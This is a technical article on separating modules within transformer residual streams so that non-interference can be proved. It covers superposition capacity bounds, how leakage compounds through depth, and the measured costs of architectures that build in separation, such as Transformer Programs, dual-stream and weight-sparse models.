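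They did not try to separate modules. The learned keys can overlap, and the model applies LayerNorm to the matrix. Exact separation would require fixed orthogonal keys and separate normalisation for each block. Their experiments don't show how well a model with both would train.

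## How much capacity does approximate separation give back, and what guarantee is left?

Exact separation of every module would require GPT-2 small's residual stream to be 25 times as wide. If the modules can overlap slightly, so that the forbidden virtual weights are small instead of zero, many more directions fit into the same width, but a proof has to allow for some leakage between modules.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

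*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. One network was trained to store five features of different importance in two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were rarely zero, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

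*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses two features in one dimension to explain why rare features can share space. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. Then ReLU(h) gives f₁ and ReLU(−h) gives f₂, unless both features are 1, in which case h is 0 and both readings are wrong. If p is 1% and the features are independent, this happens on one input in 10,000. A network that reserved the dimension for f₁ would miss f₂ on one input in 100. The ReLU is needed because a linear reader of h can account for at most half of either feature's variance.

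In a wide stream, the overlaps can be much smaller. The overlap of two vectors of length 1 is the size of their dot product, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie on the same line. At most d such vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of vectors with overlaps below a fixed limit ε grows exponentially with d. They refer to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about mapping many points into few dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them.

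A counting argument shows where the exponential comes from. If two vectors have coordinates that are all 1/√d or −1/√d, their dot product is an average of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and for most pairs these nearly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, at most a fraction 2 exp(−dε²/2) of all such vectors overlap a given one by more than ε. So if we pick vectors one at a time and discard those that overlap each new pick by more than ε, we can pick at least ½ exp(dε²/2) of them before we run out.

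| Largest overlap allowed | Directions guaranteed at width 768 | Directions guaranteed at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 390 million |
| 0.15 | 2,800 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.2 | 2.3 million | 2 × 10³⁵ |

At width 768, this argument doesn't help if overlap is limited to 0.1, because the stream already has room for 768 exactly orthogonal directions. Looser limits allow many directions even in narrow streams. For example, *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) reports that at least 12,713,167 lines fit into 100 dimensions with at least 60° between any two, which means an overlap of at most 0.5.

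Small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee accurate readings when many features are active together. If k other features are active, each with a value of at most 1 and an overlap of at most μ, a reading can be off by as much as kμ. With ten other active features and overlaps of 0.2, the error could reach 2, twice the maximum value of a feature. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads every combination of k active features to a fixed accuracy needs a width that grows almost as fast as k², though only logarithmically with the total number of features. Decoders that solve an optimisation problem for each input need a width that grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor, but a module has only its linear reading matrix R followed by g.

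### Computing takes more room than storing

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them does. For the tasks they study, a network with n neurons can compute at most a constant multiple of n²/log n features, whereas the number it can store grows exponentially with n.

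In their main task, the inputs are true-or-false values, and each of m′ output features is the AND of two inputs. The proof counts how many different tasks one architecture must be able to perform:

1. Fix m′ different pairs of inputs. The network could have to output their ANDs in any of m′! orders, and each order is a different function.
2. The architecture is the same for all these functions, so only the parameters can distinguish them. Almost all of the functions need at least log₂(m′!) bits of parameters, which is roughly m′ log₂ m′.
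3. A network with a constant number of n × n matrices and a constant number of bits per parameter has only a constant times n² bits. So m′ log m′ can be at most a constant times n², which gives the bound.

For 1,000 ANDs, log₂(1000!) is about 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per parameter, that takes 1,067 parameters, about as many as in a 33 × 33 matrix.

The bound still holds if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed fraction ε of the test inputs, for any ε below one half. In this case, Adler and Shavit count only functions that differ from each other on more than a fraction 2ε of these inputs. The network's answers then agree with the intended function more often than with any other counted function, so they still identify it, as in an error-correcting code.

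The proof depends on the order of the outputs. If the order doesn't matter, Adler and Shavit can prove only that the parameters need a number of bits proportional to m′, when the error rate is below one eighth and m′ is at most half the number of possible pairs. The bound also applies only to an architecture that must handle every task in the family. Shi and colleagues describe a construction that, because its task is fixed in advance, can compute the ANDs of all pairs of d inputs with a width of only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

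The bound still leaves much to gain. For n = 768, n²/log₂ n is about 62,000, although the unknown constant could change this number considerably. Adler and Shavit also give a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m′ log m′ neurons. They assume that at most two inputs are active. If every input appears in only a few ANDs, the network works as follows:

1. It gives each AND a "channel", which is a random set of neurons, and sends both of that AND's inputs to it.
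2. Each active input adds 1 to every neuron in the channel. The network subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which leaves 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise.
3. Channels share some neurons, so an AND that is true also triggers a few neurons in other channels. The network averages over each channel, which makes these stray signals small, and then a threshold sets them to zero.

The final answers are exact even though the channels overlap, so one can chain such networks to any depth without accumulating errors. Inputs that appear in many ANDs need different treatment. Allowing v active inputs increases the number of neurons by a factor of about v 2^v log m, where m is the number of inputs. For v = 10, this factor is about 10,240 log m.

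### Whole subspaces are harder to separate

Large overlaps are harder to avoid because modules write to subspaces rather than single directions. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional stream typically overlap by about 0.036. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces, the squared cosines in Yamagiwa and colleagues' projection kernel average 1/12, so a typical unit vector in one subspace has a component of length about 0.29 in the other.

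The largest cosine matters most for a proof, because a module could happen to write along exactly that direction. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derives how the angles are distributed when the dimensions are large. If both subspaces take up a fraction α of the width, his formula puts the upper end of the squared cosines at

4α(1 − α)

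With α = 1/12 this is 11/36, so the largest cosine is about 0.55. More than half of what one head writes along its worst direction could therefore reach a head that should ignore it.

Randomly placed heads would need a stream of about 25,500 dimensions to reduce the largest cosine to 0.1. That is almost three times the 9,216 dimensions needed to separate all 144 heads of GPT-2 small exactly. Random placement would save dimensions only in a model with more than about 400 heads of this size.

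A designer could place the subspaces more carefully, but linear algebra limits how much this can achieve. Suppose N heads write k numbers each, and each head has a reader with R_i W_i = I that recovers its output. We now allow the forbidden products R_i W_m to be nonzero, as long as none of them passes on more than a fraction c of any vector's length. The matrix M = R W, which contains all these products, has Nk ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most d. For any matrix, the square of the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is at most the rank times the sum of all squared entries. The squared entries of M therefore add up to at least (Nk)²/d. The products R_i W_i contribute Nk to this sum, and each of the N(N − 1) forbidden products contributes at most kc². It follows that

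d ≥ Nk / (1 + (N − 1)c²)

With c = 0, the inequality is the dimension budget for exact separation. With k = 1, it gives the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues cite for single directions. For 144 heads in 768 dimensions, c must be at least 0.277 however we choose the subspaces and readers. To reach c = 0.1, the stream would need at least 3,793 dimensions. Satisfying the inequality doesn't guarantee that such an arrangement exists.

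### Following the error through depth

We can still prove a bound despite the leakage by comparing two runs in which the output of module i differs by a vector of length at most D. The direct change in what a later module k reads is at most D times the size of R_k W_i, where the size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The sensitivity of module k, or its Lipschitz constant, is the most its output can change per unit of change in what it reads. The gain from i to k is this sensitivity times the size of R_k W_i. If the gain is 0.01, the direct effect on the output of k is at most 0.01 D.

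We also have to count indirect leaks. Let S be the sum of the changes in all outputs so far, starting with S = D. If the gain between any two modules is at most c, the next module's output changes by at most cS, and S becomes at most (1 + c)S. After n modules in sequence, it is at most

(1 + c)ⁿ D

With a gain of 0.01 and 144 modules, the growth factor is 1.01^144, or about 4.2. The last module's own output changes by at most 0.01 × 1.01^143 D, or about 0.04 D. This is about four times the direct leak because it includes the indirect routes. For the heads in GPT-2 small's 12 layers, the growth factor is slightly lower, 1.12^12 or about 3.9, because heads in the same layer can't affect each other.

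These figures are for the worst case, in which all the leaks point in the same direction. If the leaks pointed in random directions, their squared magnitudes would add instead, and the growth factor would be about (1 + c²)^(n/2). The table compares the two factors for modules with a sensitivity of 1 and gives the smallest width that the inequality above allows for 144 heads.

| Largest forbidden virtual weight | Least width for 144 heads | Worst-case growth | Growth with random directions |
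|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,216 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9,087 | 4.2 | 1.007 |
| 0.05 | 6,789 | 1,100 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 3,793 | 910,000 | 2.0 |
| 0.277 | 768 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 210 |

With a limit of 0.01, the worst-case bound is useful, but the stream can be at most 1.4% narrower than for exact separation. With a limit of 0.1, the stream might be less than half as wide, but the worst-case bound is useless. The same conflict arises for any number of modules N. Setting the limit c to 1/N keeps the growth factor below e (about 2.7), but the possible saving in width is then only about 1/N. Approximate separation of whole modules therefore saves hardly any width if every connection between them is forbidden and the proof has to cover the worst case in this way.

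Permitted connections make the bound worse because they pass on leaks as well as the intended results. Exact separation avoids this problem because there are no leaks to amplify. With approximate separation, a leak of 0.01 that enters a chain of ten permitted connections, each with a gain of 2, could grow to about 10.

The sensitivity may also be hard to bound. It is 1 for a set of ReLU neurons, but an attention head multiplies parts of its input together, so its sensitivity grows with the norm of the input. A bound for a head therefore holds only for streams up to a stated norm. Ordinary normalisation would add the leak through the shared scale factor.

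The frame condition degrades more slowly than non-interference. Suppose a statement depends on P x. If module m writes a vector of length at most B_m, it changes P x by at most the size of P W_m times B_m. These changes add up across modules but don't compound, because each bound B_m holds whatever module m reads. If 144 modules each write a vector of length at most 1 and each P W_m has a size of at most 0.01, P x changes by at most 1.44. This bound guarantees a contract such as "the third coordinate is 20, give or take 2" if the value starts within 0.5 of 20, but it can't guarantee "the third coordinate is exactly 20".

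An approximate guarantee is also not enough to protect a secret. If a module reads a forbidden number at 1% of its original size, a later module with large weights can multiply it by 100 and recover it, unless something else obscures it. A bound on the final change in the output covers this case only if it includes all such amplification. However, this approach avoids Wurm's objection that any interference, however small, violates the exact property.

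### What sparsity assumes

A guarantee can't rely on the typical figures in the table, even though they are far better than the worst case. The weights come from training, so the leaks may not point in random directions, and the proof must also cover a module that always writes along the worst direction. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

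Sparsity can improve the worst case itself, because only the few features active on any one input can leak into a reading. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions and stores features that are either 0 or 1, with overlaps of at most 0.1. By the counting argument, it has room for 390 million of them. If no more than five are active at once, the others change a reading by at most 0.5 when the feature being read is off and by at most 0.4 when it is on. A threshold at 0.55 therefore always recovers the exact value. Thresholding removes the error before it can accumulate, as in Adler and Shavit's construction, but it doesn't work for features that can take any value.

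The limit of five active features is then a precondition we have to prove. A record of which features were active together on ordinary text doesn't prove it, since an unusual text could activate a sixth. If we assume only that each feature is active with a small probability, we can prove only that errors are unlikely.

Features are plausibly sparse, and so are ReLU neurons, which output exactly zero when inactive. Attention heads are less plausibly sparse, because their softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head usually writes something at every position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. So a designer could reserve exact blocks for a few important results and let the rest of the model share the remaining width.

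### Compressing a model that starts out separate

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment that shows what can happen when a model with exact separation has to fit into a narrower stream. Tracr is a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small programming language, into transformer weights. It reserves an orthogonal subspace for each variable throughout the network and omits normalisation.

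One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled model has a 14-dimensional stream, with 12 dimensions for the embedding and one for each of two variables. A feed-forward layer sets the first variable to 1 wherever the token is x, and an attention head then averages this variable over the positions so far and writes the result to the second variable.

Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix to compress these 14 dimensions into fewer. All modules read and write through this matrix, and their weights stay fixed. The training penalised wrong outputs and differences from what each layer of the original model computes. In the compiled model, the virtual weight between a module that writes variable a and one that reads a different variable b was zero. After compression, it is proportional to c_a · c_b, where c_a and c_b are the directions to which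 the matrix maps a and b.

The compressed model needed at least six dimensions to perform essentially as well as the original. At eight dimensions, the embedding's entry for x and the two variables mostly had separate dimensions, though the first variable partly shared space with the entry for x, which carries almost the same information. The position numbers were stored in non-orthogonal directions, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time. The matrix also dropped the entries for the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't need, so part of the saving came from deleting unused information rather than from superposition.

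The result was less reassuring for a second program, which sorts a list of numbers. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's averaged only about 0.8. The original stores each number's target position by setting one of several dimensions to 1, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. A contract such as "this dimension is 1 if the number belongs in third place" would then no longer hold. Lindner and colleagues conclude that compressed models may not stay faithful to the original program, despite the penalty for deviating from it.

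### Fitting many small networks into one

*Circuits in Superposition*, a later theoretical post by researchers at Apollo Research, considers small networks that share one large network, which are a closer parallel to modules than single features are. It argues that the number of small networks that fit depends on their total number of parameters, not on their number of neurons. Adler and Shavit likewise view parameters as the better measure of how many features a network can compute.

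*Circuits in Superposition* originally underestimated how errors grow with depth. A comment on it points out that the noise estimate is right for one layer but that the noise compounds from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* confirms that the errors become too large over several layers and modifies the construction to fix this.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-coded weights that make a network perform many small rotations, each on two-dimensional inputs. A comment there reports that the updated framework works when

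T(d/D)² < 0.004

where T is the number of small networks, d is the width of each and D is the width of the large one. The small networks have more neurons in total than the large one only if Td is greater than D. Both conditions can be true only if D is more than 250 times d. For small networks of width 64, the large one would have to be more than 16,000 wide. The comment notes that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition.

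It is unclear whether ordinary training finds such arrangements. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies dense circuits in a toy model of the AND task, notes that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights to limit interference. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a 50-neuron network that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which seemed to show computation in superposition. But later researchers traced the advantage to unintended mixing of features in the task, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing.

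A third study removed the mixing from the start and changed how training penalises errors. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each feature and sharing each neuron among 10 to 12 features. Its outputs were too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The study gives no bound on the network's error that holds for every input.

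## What has separation cost in models built to have it?

We can calculate how many dimensions separation needs, but to learn how much it harms a model's predictions, researchers have to train a separated model and compare it with an ordinary one of similar size. Several published designs build in at least part of the separation. Most were meant to make models easier to understand or reduce their memory use, so each design meets some of the conditions for a proof but not others.

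### Variables with their own blocks

Friedman and colleagues call their design a Transformer Program. Its residual stream is a set of named variables. Each variable has k possible values and its own block of k coordinates, where a single 1 marks the current value. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position. Each attention head reads three variables, one each for its query, key and value, and appends one new variable to the stream.

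A gate selects each variable that a head reads. If the stream holds m variables, the gate is a list π₁, …, π_m with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the reading matrix is

R = (π₁ I, π₂ I, …, π_m I)

where I is the k × k identity matrix. R x is then exactly the block of the selected variable. With L layers of H heads, the final width of the stream is

(2 + L × H) × k

In a small model with two layers of one head each and k = 10, the residual stream has a width of 40. That model learned an induction head and got every test answer right. With GPT-2 small's 144 heads and k equal to its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the width would be 7.3 million. For ordinary text, Friedman and colleagues therefore describe each word by several variables with 32 or 64 values each.

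Every frame condition holds because modules only append, as in the disentangled transformer. The gates also limit what each module reads, which the disentangled transformer doesn't do. A head depends directly on at most three variables, so the graph of possible influences has few arrows, and the path argument can rule out many influences. Only the final classifier reads the whole stream. However, training determines the gates and therefore the flow policy. A designer could impose a policy by removing the forbidden variables from each gate's options.

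Friedman and colleagues convert the trained model into an equivalent Python program. They tested the design on seven small tasks with short inputs. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated these tasks in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* and also counted how often the complete answer was right. The table gives the best model's scores for each task, in percent.

| Task | Correct tokens (2023) | Correct tokens (2026) | Correct whole answers (2026) |
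|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Count each symbol | 100.0 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Count symbols that are equally frequent | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |

In Friedman and colleagues' comparison, standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of these tasks. The exceptions were the two counting tasks, perhaps because Transformer Programs have a type of head designed for counting. Raising the vocabulary size and maximum length from 8 to 16 reduced the accuracy of both kinds of model, but it reduced that of Transformer Programs more. In the hardest setting, their accuracy was more than 50 percentage points lower than that of standard transformers.

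On ordinary text, the two designs performed about equally well. In one task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, the Transformer Program had an F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, of 76.1, and the standard transformer had 70.5. But the best Transformer Program had two layers of eight heads, so its stream grew from 128 dimensions to at least 704, while the standard model's stayed at 128.

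The Transformer Program scored 3 points below the standard transformer on sorting questions by topic (85.6% against 88.6%) and within 1 point of it on three other text classification tasks. Those three are a weak test, because a simple method that ignores word order beat the standard transformer on two of them and came within about 2 points of it on the third.

### Why Transformer Programs fall behind

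Separation itself doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. For many of the tasks, Friedman and colleagues could write a Transformer Program by hand that solves the task perfectly, but training didn't find it.

They examined this problem in the task of reversing a sequence, with 16 symbols and up to 16 positions. In their handwritten solution, one head finds the length of the sequence, a feed-forward layer subtracts the current position from it, and a second head copies the symbol at the resulting position. They initialized parts of the model to match this solution, left the rest random, and trained each version three times.

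| Parts that start at random | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
| Only the internal feed-forward weights and the classifier | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Also what the feed-forward layer reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| Also what the first head reads | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Also what the second head reads | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| Also how the second head matches queries to keys | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |

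Each of the last four rows has the same random parts as the second row, plus one more. Training mostly failed when it had to determine what even one head reads. A flow policy written in advance would narrow the options, but matching queries to keys would still be difficult.

The gates also make training harder because gradient descent can't directly adjust a choice between zero and one. Training therefore starts with mixtures, in which a head reads a weighted average of several variables, and gradually sharpens each mixture into a single choice. Lee and colleagues found that this sharpening can undo what the model has learned. Partway through training on addition, a model using mixtures got 90.50% of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.16% right. By the end of training, the score with mixtures had fallen to 56.12%.

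Five models trained on improved examples to count equally frequent symbols all scored above 99.89% with mixed choices. Once the choices were final, only one still scored 100%, and the worst scored 32.0%. This drop in accuracy comes from learning exact choices, so it needn't occur with structural zeros, which stay the same throughout training.

Lee and colleagues also show that separation can protect a module's result without making the model's answer correct. One of their programs ranks symbols by how often they occur. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answers 4, 4, 1. One head meets its contract by correctly counting four 4s, and no other module can change that count, but the classifier uses it wrongly. At the second place in the answer, the other variables give the symbol 3 a score of 15.894 and the symbol 4 a score of 15.797. The classifier then uses the count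 to subtract 8.584 from the score for 3 and only 1.445 from the score for 4, so the program outputs 4.

Proving the whole program correct remained slow. For one program, a solver took about 100 minutes to check all inputs of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the program on every input of length eight instead.

For the simpler counting task, a solver found a fault in a program that had a perfect score on the sampled test set. The program answered 6 when the input contained seven copies of the same symbol. It had counted correctly, but no training example had the answer 7, so the classifier had no label for 7. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols correctly.

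### Later versions of the design

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) use single numbers as variables instead of blocks of k coordinates, so each variable takes up only one dimension. Each module in their Discrete Transformer appends its result to the stream, and each small feed-forward unit usually reads two numbers. The frame conditions still hold.

Zhang and colleagues compared programs extracted from trained Discrete Transformers with programs extracted from recurrent networks. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the Discrete Transformer programs were perfect on 20 and the recurrent network programs on 21. This comparison doesn't show what an ordinary transformer of the same size would have achieved. Zhang and colleagues say they deliberately gave up some of what a transformer can express. Computations that combine information from many positions may need more layers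 as the text gets longer.

One of their experiments shows that forbidding a connection doesn't always reduce accuracy. The task was to predict the position y of a spring from earlier positions and an input x, and the model normally learned

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

Zhang and colleagues then hid the two most recent positions from the model. It learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead, which follows from applying the first formula twice. Most tasks may not have such an alternative.

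Another successor, Adaptive Transformer Programs (2025), changes the attention mechanism and how training sharpens the model's choices. When Lee and colleagues tested their own implementation of it on frequency ranking, the average share of correct tokens fell from 81.8% to 65.0%. The drop may be due as much to their implementation as to the method.

### Separate streams for attention and feed-forward layers

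Kerce and Fox trained their Dual-Stream Transformer on standard next-token prediction. The model holds two vectors at each position, each as wide as an ordinary residual stream. The token stream starts as the embedding, and the context stream starts at zero. Attention layers add only to the token stream and feed-forward layers add only to the context stream, so neither kind of layer can overwrite what the other has stored.

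The restrictions on reading are much weaker. Value matrices read only the token stream, but queries, keys and feed-forward layers read the sum of both streams. A feed-forward layer can therefore still influence where any later head attends, and so what that head copies.

A stricter version keeps the token stream equal to the embedding, and all modules write to the context stream. Every virtual weight from a module to a value matrix is then zero, so heads can copy only information about the original tokens. Kerce and Fox compared both versions with a single-stream model.

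| Version | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| One stream | 2.58 |
| Two streams | 2.67 |
| Two streams, token stream never changes | 2.66 |

Separating the streams raised the error by about 3.5%, and the stricter version did no worse than the other.

Kerce and Fox also divide each stream into one block per head, normalise the blocks separately, and vary how much information passes between blocks. With "independent" mixing, a head copies values from and writes to only its own block. With "Kronecker" mixing, whole blocks can pass between heads, scaled by one weight for each pair of heads. For eight heads, this takes 64 weights per matrix instead of 262,144. A designer could enforce part of a flow policy by setting some of the 64 weights to zero.

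| Mixing in attention | Mixing in feed-forward layers | Prediction error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker | Unrestricted | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Unrestricted | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

Restricting the feed-forward layers raised the error more than restricting attention did, which fits the earlier finding that feed-forward layers are harder to separate. The percentages make the effect look small because the error is a logarithm. In perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, the first row is 11.2 and the last is 13.7, an increase of about 22%.

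The 7.9% covers only part of the design's performance penalty, because the baseline in the first row already has two streams, although Kerce and Fox describe it as equivalent to a standard transformer. The penalty for having two streams comes from a different experiment, with a larger vocabulary, shorter training and Kronecker mixing in attention. Adding the two penalties gives about 11%, which is only a rough guess.

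Even the model in the last row is far from non-interference, because its queries and keys still read every block. If they read only their own block, the model would amount to several narrow transformers running in parallel and combined only at the output. Kerce and Fox did not test that version, and it would probably do worse. However, with eight heads, the independent matrices have only an eighth as many weights as the unrestricted ones, so part of the 7.9% may come from having fewer weights rather than from keeping the heads apart.

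These models are also small (the paper gives both 23 and 29 million parameters), and Kerce and Fox trained them on school materials. They warn that separation may reduce performance more in larger models and on more varied text. Two tables also list different errors, 2.48 and 2.84, for what appears to be the same configuration, so differences of a few hundredths may not be reliable.

In one test, the restrictions also gave attention heads more distinct roles, which should make it easier to write a flow policy for the model. Kerce and Fox checked how often each head attends to the word that a pronoun refers to. With independent attention, one head did so in 48.3% of cases, while several heads in the unrestricted model reached 25 to 30%.

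### Reversible networks

Reversible networks also split the stream in two, but they restrict reading as well as writing. RevNet, an image classifier from 2017, and Reformer, a transformer from 2020, update the two parts in turn:

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

In Reformer, F is an attention layer and G is a feed-forward layer. Neither reads the part it writes to, so we can undo both steps by computing x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂). During training, we can recalculate earlier values from later ones instead of storing them, which saves memory but means running each layer again.

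An ordinary module can't always be undone, because it may change the numbers it reads. For example, a module that adds ReLU(−x) to x turns both −1 and −2 into 0, so the original value can't be recovered from the result.

The split guarantees that the virtual weight is zero between each layer and itself, and between any two attention layers, since all attention layers write to the first part and read only the second. One attention layer can therefore influence another only through a feed-forward layer, just as Red can influence Black only through Crypto and Bypass in Rushby's example. An induction head would need a feed-forward layer to pass on the previous token.

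This guarantee separates few modules. Each feed-forward layer can read the entire first part and each attention layer the entire second part, so almost every layer can still affect almost every later one, directly or through other layers. Reversibility preserves the information in the network as a whole, but it doesn't protect individual results. A later attention layer can still add to an earlier one's result, and a layer that reads that result then gets the wrong number.

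*Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives reversible language models from hyperbolic differential equations, the kind that describe waves. It also describes how to convert an existing model into a reversible one by fine-tuning. If existing models could also be converted to designs with stronger separation, developers could avoid training those designs from scratch.

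### Models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code, removing individual connections instead of dividing the stream into parts. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

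Each neuron then reads and writes only a few coordinates of the stream. Suppose the stream has 2,000 coordinates, and each neuron reads two of them and writes to two, chosen at random. The chance that one neuron reads a coordinate that another writes to is about 4 in 2,000, so 99.8% of the virtual weights between neurons are exactly zero. Whole layers still overlap, because in a layer of 8,000 such neurons, an average of eight would write to each coordinate.

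Training determines which weights stay nonzero, so these zeros aren't structural, and further training could change which weights are zero. A designer could fix the pattern after training, and any later training would then preserve the zeros. GPT-2-style models also normally use a shared normalisation factor, which lets modules influence each other despite the zeros.

To measure how far the models keep different tasks apart, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else held at its average value. These parts had about one sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding parts of an ordinary model with the same prediction error.

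The part of the model that closes strings uses two neurons in a feed-forward layer and one attention head. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. A proof that covers every input would also have to account for the other 32. But 41 connections are few enough to examine one by one, which isn't practical in an ordinary model.

For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero worsens the model's predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its predictions and the separation of tasks, but takes more computation. The zeros save little computation during training because Gao and colleagues still calculate an update for every weight. They call their sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.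 They also had difficulty keeping the models easy to understand beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. This would help with writing contracts, which requires knowing what the numbers in the stream mean.

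### A design that improved performance

Some separation can make a model better. Instead of summing the outputs of earlier layers, attention residuals, which the Kimi team introduced in 2025, store each one separately and let each attention or feed-forward layer read its own weighted mixture of them:

h = α₀ s₀ + α₁ s₁ + α₂ s₂ + …

Here s₀ is the embedding and the other s are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights α are positive, add up to 1, and depend on how well each output matches a learned query vector.

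Since no layer changes a stored output, every frame condition holds for the stored vectors. Storing all the outputs takes 25 times the usual width for a model with GPT-2 small's dimensions, the same as the budget for exact separation. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) also describes the need to keep all earlier outputs at full width as the method's drawback.

In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) also divide the width into slices, each with its own weights α, so one slice can read mostly from layer 3 while another reads mostly from layer 10. The table shows the prediction error for models trained from scratch on the same text.

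| Parameters | Ordinary stream | Stored outputs, one mixture | Stored outputs, 4 or 8 slices | Stored outputs, 16 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.031 | 2.970 | 2.969 | 2.996 |
| 350 million | 2.997 | 2.876 | 2.848 | 2.895 |
| 1 billion | 2.894 | 2.759 | 2.754 | 2.825 |

Most of the improvement came from storing the outputs separately. Slicing the width added little at 100 million and 1 billion parameters and somewhat more at 350 million. Using 16 slices did worse than a single mixture at every size. But on a second collection of text, the billion-parameter model with one mixture did worse than an ordinary transformer, while the sliced version kept its advantage. Luo and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

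They estimate that an ordinary billion-parameter model would need about 1.7 times as much computation to reach the same error. But reading all the stored outputs slows training. Even with specially written software, training ran at 55 to 88% of normal speed, which could cancel much of the benefit.

The weights α are never exactly zero, so every layer reads from every earlier one and the design doesn't provide non-interference. Each layer also reads all the slices together, so the slices don't keep modules apart either. But the notation in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* allows each layer to draw on any subset of the earlier outputs. If the flow policy determined this subset, forbidden outputs would affect neither the mixture nor its weights.

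The next normalisation step would also be harmless, since it would act on a mixture of only permitted outputs. By the same induction as before, a layer could then influence another only along permitted paths. This would separate whole layers but not the heads within them. Luo and colleagues' models could read every earlier output, so their results don't show how much a policy would reduce performance.

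### Separate modules for separate data

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, use non-interference to protect training data. In their example, a company trains a programming assistant on all its code, but each employee may see only some of it. They divide the data into domains, such as one per code repository, and give each user a list a of permitted domains. The model satisfies non-interference if

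M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

for every request x and any two training sets D and D′ that contain the same data in the permitted domains. M_D(a, x) stands for the probabilities that a model trained on D gives to all possible outputs.

Training a separate model for every possible list would satisfy this condition, but 20 domains would require over a million models. Tiwari and colleagues instead train one small module, called an expert, on each domain. For each request, the system selects the most relevant of the permitted experts and combines either their outputs or their weights. The forbidden experts don't run, so they can't affect the answer through the residual stream or normalisation.

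The choice of experts can itself leak information. Many multi-expert systems train the selector on all the data, so forbidden data could affect which experts answer, even if those experts were never trained on it. Tiwari and colleagues therefore select and combine experts using only information from permitted domains.

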